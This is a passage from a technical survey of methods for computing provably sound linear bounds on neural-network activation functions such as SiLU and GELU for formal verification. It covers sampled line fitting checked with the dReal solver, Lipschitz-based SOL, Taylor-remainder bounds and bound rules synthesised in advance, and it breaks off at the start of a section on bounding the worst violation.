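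The library's soundness theorem covers a custom operation only if the user's class is correct, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, the library's default method for output ranges uses only the values at the two ends of the interval, which is valid for monotonic functions. SiLU looks almost monotonic on a plot, but on [−2, 2] it dips to −0.2785, while the default would return the range [−0.2384, 1.7616]. Later layers would then use an input interval that is too narrow, and every bound that depends on it could be false.

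A custom node can compute its bounds rather than use a formula derived by hand. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the library has no joint bounds for functions that couple several variables, as equations of motion often do. They add nodes that bound such a function as a whole. Their method starts from a proven enclosure made of flat pieces, with known heights at the points of a grid. For any slope, it chooses the highest plane that stays at or below the enclosure at every grid point. Because the pieces are flat, the plane then stays at or below the enclosure everywhere, so the verifier can tune the slope freely.

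LinSyn also plugs into the library as a bounding module. It treats SiLU as one function of x, so the impossible pair x = −2 and s = 0.8808 never arises. However, it has to establish soundness separately for each interval.

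## Fitting lines to samples and checking them with an SMT solver

A program can find a nearly correct line for SiLU without using the function's curvature or the product in its formula. It computes the function at a few points and picks the best line that stays on the correct side of them. This line is only a candidate bound, because it may cross the curve between the samples. The program therefore estimates how far the line crosses, moves it up or down by that amount, and has the result checked. This move, called the shift, changes the line's intercept but not its slope.

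### Earlier methods for fixed functions

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019) applies this idea to rotated and shifted images. When an image turns by an unknown angle φ, each pixel's value is a complicated function of φ, and bounding its computation one step at a time loses too much precision. Their system, DeepG, samples the whole function instead. In one example, φ lies between 0 and π/4, and DeepG computes a pixel's value at five random angles. The best lower line for these samples is 1.07 − 0.9φ. To bound how far this line rises above the function, DeepG splits the range of angles and uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change. It finds a bound of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.9φ. Balunović and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the area between the line and the function is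 very likely to be as close to the minimum as desired, apart from the tolerance.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sampling for the products in LSTMs, such as sigmoid(x)·y, but calculates the shift exactly. The gap between the function and a plane over a rectangle is smallest at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. For sigmoid(x)·y, any such interior point is a saddle, not a minimum. The gap is linear in y on the edges where x is fixed, and on the other two edges the condition is a quadratic equation in sigmoid(x), so the verifier, PROVER, needs to evaluate the gap at no more than eight points. The product sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) also requires solving a fourth-degree equation for the interior. The method is fast,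 but someone has to derive new equations for every new function.

*DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen et al., 2020) bounds functions of four variables, for which such equations are impractical. It tries to prove that a recurrent network's outputs stay almost the same when its weights are rounded from 32 to 16 bits, so it needs bounds on differences between two LSTM products. A general-purpose search estimates the largest and smallest values of these differences. DiffRNN then checks the estimates with dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, in this case a formula about real numbers. If dReal cannot confirm the range, DiffRNN widens it slightly and tries again.

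These bounds are constants, not sloped lines. DiffRNN solved all 600 problems on LSTMs that recognise human activities from phone sensors, but none on LSTMs that recognise handwritten digits. Mohammadinejad and colleagues explain that the ranges became loose after two steps of the input sequence, which left dReal with much larger regions to search.

Paulsen and Wang, who both worked on DiffRNN, then combined the sampled lines with the solver's check in LinSyn, which needs only the function's definition and an interval.

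### The candidate line

LinSyn spaces its samples evenly over the interval [l, u] and solves one linear program for each line. For the lower line, the program maximises the area under ax + b while keeping the line at or below the function at every sample. This area is (u − l)·(a·m + b), where m is the midpoint of the interval, so it is linear in a and b, as a linear program requires.

For SiLU on [−2, 2], the midpoint is 0 and the area is 4b, so the linear program simply maximises b. Take four samples, at −2, −2/3, 2/3 and 2. SiLU's values there are −0.2384, −0.2262, 0.4405 and 1.7616. The two middle samples give the constraints

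−(2/3)a + b ≤ −0.2262 and (2/3)a + b ≤ 0.4405.

Adding them gives 2b ≤ 0.2143, so b is at most 0.1072, with equality only if a = 0.5. The lower candidate is therefore 0.5x + 0.1072. It easily satisfies the constraints at the outer samples, but it is unsound because it lies 0.1072 above the curve at x = 0. The upper candidate is the chord, 0.5x + 0.7616, because both ends of the interval are samples.

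DeepG and PROVER replace the exact area by a sum over random samples. Maximising that sum makes the line as high as possible at the average position of the samples, which may differ from the midpoint unless the samples are evenly spaced.

Adding a sample can make the final line worse. With five samples, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the sample at 0 forces b ≤ 0, and every slope between 0.2689 and 0.7311 allows b = 0. These slopes tie in the linear program, so it can return any of them. If it returns 0.2689x, the line must move down by 0.0544 to be sound, which leaves 0.22 more area than 0.5x, or 7% of the minimum for the pair. Halving the distance between samples reduces this loss to about a quarter, so a moderately fine grid is enough.

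In principle, a solver could find the best sound line in one step if it could handle a formula of the form "there are coefficients a and b such that for all x the line is sound". Zufferey (2016) listed such formulas among the next steps for dReal, and Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, developed a method for them that combines interval reasoning, numerical optimisation and a search for counterexamples. Paulsen and Wang found this approach very slow, so LinSyn uses the linear program to choose the coefficients and the solver only to check the result.

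### The shift

To estimate the shift, LinSyn minimises the gap between the function and the candidate. For the lower line of the example, the gap is

SiLU(x) − 0.5x − 0.1072.

LinSyn samples this gap and starts from the point where it is lowest. L-BFGS-B, a standard method for minimising a function within fixed limits, then uses the derivative to reduce the gap further. In the example, it ends at x = 0, where the gap is −0.1072. Moving the line down by 0.1072 recovers 0.5x, the best lower line.

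L-BFGS-B is usually accurate to about 10⁻⁸, but this accuracy isn't guaranteed, so LinSyn adds padding of 10⁻⁶ + 2δ to the shift, where δ is dReal's tolerance. Paulsen and Wang set δ to 10⁻⁷, so the padding is 0.0000012 and the line becomes 0.5x − 0.0000012. LinSyn then uses dReal to check whether this line is sound. If the check fails, LinSyn repeatedly moves the line down by another 10⁻⁶ and checks again until dReal confirms that the line is sound.

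None of these steps uses convexity, so LinSyn runs the same program on [−6, 0], where the midpoint tangent is unsound. Fitting a lower line to four samples gives −0.0559x − 0.3502, which is 0.0080 above the curve near x = −1.6. After LinSyn shifts the line down, the area between it and the curve is 0.015 larger than for the best lower line. This excess is about 1.4% of the smallest possible area between the lower and upper lines.

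L-BFGS-B can also miss the gap's global minimum, since it finds only a local one. Paulsen and Wang expect this to be rare because most activation functions give the gap few local minima. Wavy functions such as GELUSine are an exception. On [6, 16], GELUSine is practically x + 0.1·sin(x), with crests near 7.85 and 14.14. With four samples, the upper candidate is too low by 0.0913 at the first crest and by 0.0896 at the second. If L-BFGS-B stops at the second crest, the shifted line is still too low by about 0.0017 at the first. LinSyn would then need about 1,660 further shifts of 10⁻⁶, each with its own query. The final line would be sound, but it would take far longer to compute than with a finer grid of starting points.

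Errors before the final check cannot make the result unsound. The LinSyn paper prints an example that contains such an error. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], it gives the upper candidate 0.104x + 0.649, which equals 0.805 at the sample x = 1.5, below the sigmoid's value of 0.818. If the software produced such a candidate, the shift would correct it, with only some loss of tightness.

### How dReal checks a line

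dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) developed, handles formulas with exponentials, sines and other nonlinear functions. An SMT solver looks for one solution, whereas soundness is a claim about all x. LinSyn therefore asks for a counterexample: is there an x in [−2, 2] for which SiLU(x) is less than 0.5x − 0.0000012? If there is none, the line is sound.

dReal answers this using interval arithmetic with repeated splitting. On the piece [1, 2], for example, the gap SiLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.0000012 is at least −0.27, because x·sigmoid(x) is at least 1 × 0.7311 and 0.5x is at most 1. This bound does not exclude a counterexample, so dReal splits the piece. On [1.5, 2], the gap is at least 1.5 × 0.8176 − 1 = 0.226, so dReal can discard this half. On [1, 1.5], the same calculation gives −0.019, but after one more split dReal can discard both quarters. In general, dReal discards a piece once its lower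 bound on the gap there exceeds δ. When no pieces are left, it has proved that there is no counterexample.

Most of the work is near x = 0, where the line almost touches the curve and the pieces have to be tiny. With plain interval arithmetic and halving, the lower line requires roughly 4,000 pieces. The upper line requires only about 40, because the chord meets the curve at an angle at each end and the gap widens quickly. (dReal also trims each piece by ruling out values that cannot be part of a solution, so its own counts may be lower.)

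The way the formula is written affects how long the check takes but, unlike in decomposition, does not change the lines. If the gap is written as x·(sigmoid(x) − 0.5) + 0.0000012, a single split at zero is enough, because the two factors have the same sign on each half and their product is never negative.

### Unsatisfiable and δ-satisfiable

No algorithm can decide every formula that involves the sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, made the problem solvable by allowing a small numerical error δ. For a given formula, the solver returns one of two answers:

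- "unsatisfiable" means that the formula has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable" means that a slightly weakened formula has a solution.

For example, the weakened form of f(x) = 0 is |f(x)| ≤ δ. Sometimes both answers are true, and the solver may then return either. Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always produce a correct answer if the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable, meaning that a program can calculate their values to any precision.

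For the equation f(x) = 0, the proof uses a grid fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any x and its nearest grid point. The value of f at each grid point is computed with an error below δ/8. If f is zero somewhere, the computed value at the nearest grid point must be below 3δ/8 in absolute value. If no computed value is that small, the equation has no solution. If one is, then |f| is below δ/2 at that grid point, so the weakened formula has a solution. A finite set of samples can therefore prove a claim about all x if there is a known limit on how much the function changes between them.

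For LinSyn, the weakened question is whether the gap is at most δ anywhere in the interval. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", this proves the line sound. It returns "δ-satisfiable" when it reaches a piece narrower than a set width that it still cannot discard, even though that piece may not contain a real counterexample. LinSyn accepts a line only after dReal returns "unsatisfiable", so the tolerance makes the bounds somewhat looser but never unsound.

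The tolerance is also why the line needs padding. The exact line 0.5x is sound, but it touches the curve at x = 0, so the gap there is below δ and dReal may return "δ-satisfiable" however long it runs. Once the gap is above δ everywhere, the weakened formula has no solution, so the only correct result is "unsatisfiable" and the loop of small shifts must end.

In the example, the padding on the two lines adds about 0.00001 to an area of 3.05. It matters more on very narrow intervals. On an interval 0.001 wide and centred at zero, the padded lines are nearly 40 times as far apart at the midpoint as the best lines, though still only about 0.0000025 apart. Less padding would make the lines tighter and the check slower. For a line tangent to the curve before padding, the number of pieces grows with the inverse square root of the padding, so a hundredth of the padding requires about ten times as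 many pieces.

LinSyn's guarantee also depends on dReal being correct. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) addressed this by turning the solver's steps into a logical proof that a separate program can check. They used such proofs to establish many of the inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres. LinSyn's algorithm does not use such proofs and relies on dReal's answer alone. That answer applies to exact real numbers, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

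### What LinSyn requires of a function

Sampling and L-BFGS-B only need function values, from which they can estimate derivatives, although Paulsen and Wang computed the derivatives symbolically with Mathematica. dReal has to bound the function over whole pieces, so every operation in the formula must have an interval version, a rule that takes the ranges of the operation's inputs and returns a range containing every possible result. For the exponential on [l, u], the rule returns [e^l, e^u]. For the sine, it must account for any peaks or troughs inside the interval.

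Paulsen and Wang encountered no activation function with an operation that dReal lacked. For such an operation, someone would have to write an interval version, which is far less work than deriving linear bounds. The interval version needs no tangent points or cases for inflection points, and it also serves every other function that uses the operation. LinSyn can fit lines to a function that is available only as a program that returns values, but it cannot check them.

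The formula must also be the one that the network computes. Paulsen and Wang tested GELU in its common approximate form,

0.5x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³))).

The tanh approximation of GELU is about 0.0005 larger than the original definition, x·Φ(x), at x = 2.7. This difference is about 400 times LinSyn's padding, so a line that dReal has proved sound for one version can be unsound for the other.

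### Functions of two inputs

For a function of two variables, LinSyn fits a plane αx + βy + γ. The samples form a grid over a rectangle, the linear program has three unknowns, and dReal splits the rectangle into smaller ones. The rest of the procedure is the same, so LinSyn can bound LSTM products such as x·sigmoid(y) without the equations that PROVER uses.

LinSyn's planes are not always better than those from decomposition. For x·sigmoid(y) with x and y both between −2 and 2, the volume under a plane is 16γ. The pairs of values that limited SiLU's composed lower line can occur here, and they keep γ at or below −0.7616. Decomposition already reaches that value, so LinSyn cannot find a lower plane with more volume under it. LinSyn's advantage is in functions of a single variable. On most of the image classifiers that Paulsen and Wang tested, which used functions such as SiLU and GELU, LinSyn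 certified far more images than decomposition.

LinSyn returns a single plane or line on each side of the function, which the verifier cannot adjust to improve the output bound. PROVER computes five planes for each side, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from samples of the triangles formed by its diagonals. It shifts each plane until it is sound on the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of the five is then also sound, and gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the output bound. In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, the planes with the least volume give a lower bound of −0.11 on the correct class's lead. The weighted averages raise it to 0.01, which proves the network robust.

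LinSyn could be extended in the same way, which would partly answer Kern and colleagues' objection to tuning fitted lines. If dReal had already checked a few lines for each neuron, the verifier could mix them without further queries. The slopes would be limited to those between the checked lines' slopes, and the initial checks would take several times more computation. LinSyn already needs at least two dReal queries for each neuron, one for the upper line and one for the lower, and must repeat them whenever the neuron's input interval changes.

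## Replacing the solver with a limit on how fast the function changes

Samples can prove a line sound without dReal if we know a limit on how fast the function changes. On [−2, 2], SiLU's slope is never steeper than 1.0908. At x = 0, the upper line 0.5x + 0.7616 is 0.7616 above the curve. The line's slope is 0.5, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.0908 + 0.5 = 1.5908 per unit of distance from 0. This single evaluation therefore proves the line sound on [−0.47, 0.47].

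A Lipschitz constant of f on an interval is a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y in the interval. Biktairov and Deshmukh use such constants in SOL (sampling-based optimal linear bounding). The user chooses a tolerance ε, and SOL returns sound lines whose area is within ε of the minimum. LinSyn guarantees soundness but gives no limit on the excess area.

### The best line meets the hull at the midpoint

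Biktairov and Deshmukh describe the minimum for a function that is partly convex and partly concave using the upper convex hull, the smallest concave function H that is nowhere below f on [l, u]. They prove that a sound upper line g is optimal exactly when g(m) = H(m), where m is the midpoint of the interval.

By the area identity, an optimal upper line is a sound one that is as low as possible at the midpoint m. Every sound upper line g is a concave function that is nowhere below f, and H is the smallest such function, so g(m) is at least H(m). Because H is concave, some line touches it at m and stays on or above it elsewhere. That line is also sound for f, so the lowest possible height at m is H(m), and the optimal lines are the sound lines that reach it.

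H is f itself when f is concave and the chord when f is convex, so the theorem again gives the midpoint tangent in the first case and the chord in the second. These bounds need no sampling, and they cover functions such as softplus on every interval. For a convex function of d variables on a box, only the 2^d corners constrain the upper plane, so it can be found with a small linear program.

The theorem also settles cases where both recipes fail, such as the lower line for SiLU on [−6, 0]. The lower hull is a straight segment from x = −6 to about x = −1.62 and then follows the curve. The midpoint, −3, falls within the straight part, so the only optimal lower line is the one containing that segment, about −0.0577x − 0.3612.

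### Two conditions for soundness

SOL divides the interval into cells, evaluates the function at each cell's centre, and fits the best line to these samples instead of computing the hull. It then calculates how large the gap between the line and the function must be at each cell's centre to ensure that they don't cross anywhere in that cell.

The first condition uses a Lipschitz constant L₁ of the function. In one dimension, the slope of the fitted line is also at most L₁ in size. Within a cell of half-width δ, the gap can therefore shrink by at most 2L₁δ, and the line is sound there if the gap at the centre is at least that large. (In several dimensions, the factor 2 becomes 1 + G, where G depends on the shape of the region and on the samples.)

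The second condition uses a limit L₂ on how fast the slope changes. A function with such a limit stays within L₂(x − c)²/2 of its tangent at the centre c. If the line has slope a, the required gap is

|f′(c) − a|·δ + L₂δ²/2.

SOL uses whichever requirement is smaller. The second requirement helps most where the line touches the curve, because the slopes match there and the first term is almost zero.

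A cell may fall slightly short of its requirement, because SOL can shift the line at the end. A shift changes the area by its size times the interval's width, so for SiLU on [−2, 2] with ε = 0.01, the permitted shift is 0.01/4 = 0.0025. With the first condition alone and equal cells of half-width δ, 2 × 1.0908 × δ must not exceed 0.0025. This limits δ to at most 0.00115, so covering the interval takes about 1,750 cells.

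The lower line touches the curve at x = 0. SiLU's slope changes fastest there, at a rate of 0.5, so L₂ = 0.5. Where the line and the curve have the same slope, the second condition requires a gap of 0.25δ², which is at most 0.0025 for half-widths δ up to 0.1. A cell with a half-width of 0.1 is almost 90 times as wide as the first condition allows.

### The adaptive algorithm

SOL starts with a few wide cells and repeats three steps:

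1. Fit the best line to the function values at the cell centres.
2. Subtract the actual gap at each centre from the required gap. The difference is the cell's shortfall.
3. Split every cell whose shortfall exceeds ε/(u − l) in half.

When no cell fails, SOL shifts the line by ε/(u − l) and returns it.

For the lower line of SiLU with four initial cells, the run looks like this:

| Round | Cells | Candidate lower line | Largest shortfall |
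|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5x + 0.0612 | 0.1825 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5x + 0.0155 | 0.0466 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5x + 0.0039 | 0.0117 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5x + 0.0010 | 0.0029 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.5x + 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

In each of the first four rounds, only the two cells next to zero fail. The outer cells pass while still wide because the curve is far above the line there. The final shift gives the line 0.5x − 0.0023, which leaves about 0.009 more area than the best line.

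The upper line takes eight rounds and 18 cells. The chord touches the curve at the two ends of the interval, which are never cell centres, so SOL has to shrink the outermost cells until their centres are very close to the ends.

The tolerance holds for any function with correct constants. The candidate line only has to stay at or below the function at the sampled points, so at the midpoint it is at least as high as the best sound lower line. Shifting the candidate down makes it sound, so it is then no higher at the midpoint than the best line. The shifted line is therefore below the best line there by at most the size of the shift.

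Fitting the line is a linear program, but Biktairov and Deshmukh found a faster method for one dimension. It starts with a trial height for the line at the midpoint. For an upper line, each sample to the right of the midpoint then sets a minimum slope, and each sample to the left sets a maximum. The height is feasible if no minimum exceeds a maximum, and bisection refines it. On 6,000 test problems with 500 samples each, this method was clearly faster than the general solvers Gurobi and SciPy, and also faster than an algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of samples.

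### How the work grows with accuracy

Biktairov and Deshmukh prove a worst-case running time of order ε^(−2d) for d input variables. Cells below a size proportional to ε always pass, so there are never more than about ε^(−d) cells. In the worst case, SOL adds only one cell per round, and each round takes time proportional to the number of cells.

Curves that nearly coincide with their best line are the hardest for SOL. A linear function is the extreme case: the gap is zero everywhere, so SOL has to split every cell down to the smallest size. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, explain why no better choice of samples avoids this. They study methods that use a function's values and a Lipschitz constant to find its maximum, and that must also prove how close the result is to the true maximum.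 For a constant function, the first sample is already a maximum, but proving it requires a grid over the whole region, because the function could rise between any two distant samples.

Bachoc and colleagues show that the number of evaluations is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d. For a line that touches a curve like SiLU at one point, the corresponding integral grows as the inverse square root of the tolerance. With the first condition alone, adaptive splitting would need about 180 cells for SiLU's lower line, and roughly ten times as many for a tolerance 100 times smaller. With both conditions, it needs 12 cells, and 18 for the smaller tolerance. The lower limit on evaluations does not apply to the second condition because that condition also uses the function's slopes.

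Biktairov and Deshmukh estimate that checking a line takes a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε) if the line touches the curve at isolated points where the curvature is not zero. They measured the total running time on 1,000 problems each for GELU, log-log and Swish, with interval ends drawn at random from [−3, 3]. The running time grew roughly with the square of log(1/ε), far more slowly than the worst case.

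On the same problems, SOL had a smaller average excess area and a shorter running time than LinSyn for every ε between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. At ε = 10⁻⁵, its excess was about a tenth of LinSyn's and it took a third of the time. The speed matters more than the tightness because LinSyn's excess was already small. SOL's excess at this setting is at most 0.00001, so LinSyn's average was only around 0.0001, while the smallest possible area for SiLU on [−2, 2] is 3.05. On whole networks, the two methods certify almost the same number of images.

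### Supplying a correct constant

SOL guarantees a sound bound only if the user supplies correct values for L₁ and L₂. Suppose SiLU had an extra dip of depth 0.01 at x = 0, narrow enough to fit between the samples at −0.031 and 0.031. With the constants for the ordinary SiLU, SOL would compute the same values in every round and return 0.5x − 0.0023. This line is above the bottom of the dip, so it is not a sound lower bound. The correct constants would be larger and would make SOL split the cells around zero further.

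Measuring the slope at many points is therefore not a safe way to find a constant, because it can miss the steepest place. Interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed limit. *Interval Slopes as Numerical Abstract Domain for Floating-Point Variables* (2010) describes how to apply the ordinary differentiation rules to ranges instead of numbers, one operation at a time. SiLU's derivative is

sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)).

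On [−2, 2], both sigmoid(x) and 1 − sigmoid(x) lie between 0.1192 and 0.8808. Interval arithmetic then puts the derivative between −1.44 and 2.44, so L₁ = 2.44 is a valid constant, although it is more than twice the true limit.

Splitting the region into two pieces lowers the limit to 1.77, and splitting it into four lowers it to 1.36. *Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Parameterization Using Interval-Based Global Optimization* (Nugroho, Taha and Hoang, 2020) automates this for models of physical systems such as road traffic and generators. Its program keeps an upper and a lower limit on the largest derivative and splits the region until the two are close. For these systems, too large a constant can leave a design problem without a solution, and too small a constant can lead to an unstable controller. In SOL, too large a constant only adds computing time. With L₁ = 2.44, the uniform grid for SiLU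 would need about 3,900 cells instead of 1,750.

This calculation uses the same interval rules as dReal but is needed only once per function. For SiLU, L₁ = 1.1 and L₂ = 0.5 are valid on the whole real line. A constant for a given interval can still save work. On [5, 10], SiLU is nearly straight, and its slope changes at a rate of at most 0.0195. With ε = 0.01, this local constant allows a half-width of 0.45 where the line touches the curve, while the global L₂ allows only 0.09.

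### Lipschitz checks in later methods

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a Lipschitz check for pixels of rotated, scaled or shifted images. A pixel's value has kinks where its computation moves from one group of source pixels to the next. The slope jumps at each kink, so no L₂ exists. Batten and colleagues prove that the largest slope away from the kinks is still a valid L₁, and they bound it by interval arithmetic within each smooth piece.

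Fitting two lines on each side of the function instead of one encloses less area. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, this raised the certified fraction from 20% to 48%. However, the verifier must then accept several constraints per pixel, and the one used here solves a harder optimisation problem than back-substitution does.

Like LinSyn, SOL requires a new check whenever the slope changes. SLiR, an automatic method by Kern and colleagues, avoids this by doing the Lipschitz check before any slope is chosen. It first approximates the activation function by a chain of short segments covering the input intervals of all neurons in a layer. It then shifts each segment up until that segment is proven to lie on or above the function, and likewise makes a second chain below the function. For any slope m, the upper line needs an intercept of at least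 f(x) − mx for all x in the neuron's interval. SLiR replaces f with the upper chain, so the largest value of this difference must occur at an end of a segment or of the interval. SLiR can therefore find a sound line for any slope with a few evaluations.

To shift the segments, SLiR uses the Piyavskii–Schubert method from 1972. From each sample, the method draws a line in each direction that falls as steeply as the Lipschitz constant permits. These lines form a sawtooth that lies below the function. The method evaluates the function at the lowest tip, which raises the sawtooth there, and repeats until the lowest tip is close enough to the function. Even if the method stops early, the lowest tip is a sound lower limit on the function.

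Kern and colleagues tighten the sawtooth in two ways. They allow a different Lipschitz constant on each part of the range, and they treat the segment's slope exactly. For the gap SiLU(x) − 0.5x, the usual rule adds the segment's slope to SiLU's Lipschitz constant, which allows the gap to fall by 1.0908 + 0.5 = 1.59 per unit in either direction. That limit is needed only when moving right, because the gap can fall by at most 1.0908 − 0.5 = 0.59 per unit when moving left. Across six networks with 100 images each, the two changes together raised the number of certified images from 356 to 360 and cut the total running time by about a tenth.

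Some functions can be bounded without a Lipschitz constant. The gap between the sigmoid and a line of slope m can be smallest only at the ends of the interval or where the sigmoid's slope is also m. These points satisfy sigmoid(x) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m). With m = 0.204, they are about −0.92 and 0.92. On [−2, 2], the intercept of the upper line is the largest value of sigmoid(x) − mx at these two points and the two ends, which is 0.5274. SiLU has no such formula, so SLiR uses the chains of segments for it.

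### Bounds from Taylor remainders

SOL's second condition bounds the error of a tangent, the simplest case of a Taylor remainder. A Taylor polynomial approximates a function near a point x₀ from its derivatives there. Adding a term I·(x − x₀)^k, where I is an interval, turns the approximation into upper and lower bounds. The classical method, described in Google Research's *Beyond automatic differentiation*, finds I by evaluating the k-th derivative over the whole range. For k = 2, this gives an interval for half the second derivative, whereas SOL keeps only its largest absolute value.

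The sign that SOL discards can be enough for a proof. On [−2, 2], half of SiLU's second derivative lies between 0.025 and 0.25. SiLU is therefore at least 0.5x + 0.025x² on this interval, which proves without splitting that the line 0.5x is a sound lower bound.

Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, present AutoBound, which derives narrower intervals. It starts with the best possible remainder intervals for common functions, where these are known, and combines them one operation at a time. For e^x/(2 + x) around 0 on [−1, 1], AutoBound gives a coefficient of x² between −0.14 and 0.70, compared with −2.64 to 4.04 from the classical method. *Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures in One Dimension* (2023) proves that the best intervals are at least k + 1 times narrower than the classical ones as the range shrinks to a point. For SiLU around 0 on [−2,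 2], the best interval is [0.1904, 0.25], nearly four times narrower than the classical one.

AutoBound also composes functions from elementary operations, but it keeps powers of x that linear decomposition loses. On [−2, 2], a remainder bound for the sigmoid is

sigmoid(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x + r·x², with r between −0.0482 and 0.0482.

Multiplying by x gives SiLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x² + r·x³. Since x is at most 2 in size, the last term is at most 0.0964x² in size, so

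0.5x + 0.1536x² ≤ SiLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.3464x².

The lower parabola is never below 0.5x, so this line is a sound lower bound, and it is the best possible one. Linear decomposition gave only 0.5x − 0.7616 for the same product.

Taylor bounds do less well on the upper side. A verifier needs a straight line, and the lowest line of slope 0.5 above the upper parabola is 0.5x + 1.3856, compared with 0.5x + 0.7616 for the chord. The best remainder interval only lowers this to 0.5x + 1. The loss shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so Taylor bounds are most useful on narrow intervals or for proving one side of a wider one. Streeter and Dillon apply AutoBound to optimisation and numerical integration, where a parabola is as good as a line or better. Google's AutoBound code supports SiLU, under the name swish, but may need double-precision numbers to compute accurate bounds for deeper networks.

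## Proving one rule for all intervals in advance

LinSyn and SOL need a new proof for every interval, so a verifier that uses them keeps proving nearly the same facts about the same function. An expert's formula needs only one proof, which covers every interval. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, automate that approach. Their program builds a bound rule for a given activation function and proves it sound before anyone verifies a network, so the verifier only has to evaluate the rule.

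The soundness condition now covers the interval as well as x:

for all l < u and all x in [l, u]: a_l(l, u)·x + b_l(l, u) ≤ f(x) ≤ a_u(l, u)·x + b_u(l, u).

A rule for all intervals requires finding four functions of l and u and checking them over three variables, whereas LinSyn looks for four numbers and checks them over one variable.

The simplest rule would be a table of lines. A line that is sound on [−2, 2] is also sound on every interval inside it, so a program could prove one pair of lines sound for each interval whose ends are multiples of 0.25, and round all other intervals outward. But rounding makes the bounds looser. For example, SiLU on [−1.76, 1.76] would get the lines for [−2, 2], which enclose over 20% more area than the best pair for the narrower interval.

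### A formula for each box of intervals

Paulsen and Wang use such a grid but store a formula in each cell instead of a fixed line. They treat each interval [l, u] as a point in a plane, with l on one axis and u on the other, and divide the plane into boxes with sides of 0.25. For values between −10 and 10 there are 6,400 boxes, of which 3,240 contain intervals with l < u. To find an interval's box, the verifier rounds l down and u up to a multiple of 0.25. The intervals [−1.9, 1.83] and [−2, 2] therefore share a box and its formula, but the formula uses the exact endpoints of each interval.

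Hand-derived bounds are nearly always chords or tangents, so Paulsen and Wang allow only these two templates. An upper line is either the chord or the tangent at a point g(l, u), in both cases raised by a shift ε that is the same for all intervals in a box. For lower lines, the program bounds −f from above and negates the resulting line.

To choose a template for a box, the program samples intervals from the box and looks for points where the function is above the chord. If it finds no such point on more than half of the intervals, it chooses the chord. It chose the chord for 45% of the boxes for SiLU and 57% for GELU.

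A box can contain intervals on which its template is not quite sound. In the box with l between 0 and 0.25 and u between 5.75 and 6, the chord is a sound upper line for SiLU on most intervals, but on [0.25, 6] the function rises about 0.0008 above it. The shift must cover this worst case, so the chord for [0, 6] also moves up by at least 0.0008, although it was already sound. Smaller boxes would reduce this unnecessary shifting, but more boxes would have to be proved.

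### Learning where the tangent touches

For the other boxes, the program uses examples to learn the function g, which predicts the touching point from l and u. For each sampled interval, it fits a line to points on the curve with the same kind of linear program that LinSyn uses, and searches for a point t where the curve has the same slope as the line. If the intercept of the tangent at t is within 0.01 of the fitted line's, the program keeps the pair ([l, u], t) as a training example. Otherwise it discards the pair.

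This filter removes some poor fits. With five samples of SiLU on [−2, 2], the linear program may return the lower line 0.2689x. The tangent with slope 0.2689 has an intercept of −0.0544, so the example fails the test.

The program then trains a linear regression, c₁l + c₂u + c₃, and a small ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons, and keeps whichever has the lower average error. Often the regression is enough. SiLU is convex on every interval in the box that contains [−2, 2], so the best lower line touches at the midpoint, (l + u)/2, which is a linear function of l and u. The line's slope, SiLU′((l + u)/2), is not linear in l and u. Paulsen and Wang plotted both relationships and found that the touching point is close to linear over most of the plane, while the slope is highly nonlinear in the centre.

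Predicting a touching point is also forgiving. Suppose that the model returns 0.1 instead of 0 for [−2, 2]. The tangent there is

0.5499x − 0.0025.

The tangent line is still sound because SiLU is convex here, and at the midpoint it is only 0.0025 below 0.5x. This adds 0.01 to the area between the two bounds, which is at least 3.05. An error of e in the touching point lowers the line at the midpoint by about 0.25e², so halving the error cuts the drop to a quarter. If the model predicted the intercept directly, a value 0.1 too low would lower the line by 0.1, 40 times as much.

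Errors in the predicted tangent point matter more when the function is convex on part of the interval and concave on the rest. On [−6, 0], the best lower line touches SiLU near −1.62 and meets the curve again at the left end. If the predicted point is 0.1 too far to the right, the tangent is sound and about 0.020 below the best line at the midpoint. If it is 0.1 too far to the left, the tangent is 0.050 above the function at x = −6. Shifting the line down to make it sound leaves it about 0.035 below the best line at the midpoint, and the same shift also lowers the lines for all other intervals in the box.

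### Bounding the worst violation

Nothing up to this point guarantees soundness. For an upper line, the remaining step is to bound the violation

Δ(l, u, x) = f(x) − a_u(l, u)·x − b_u(l, u)

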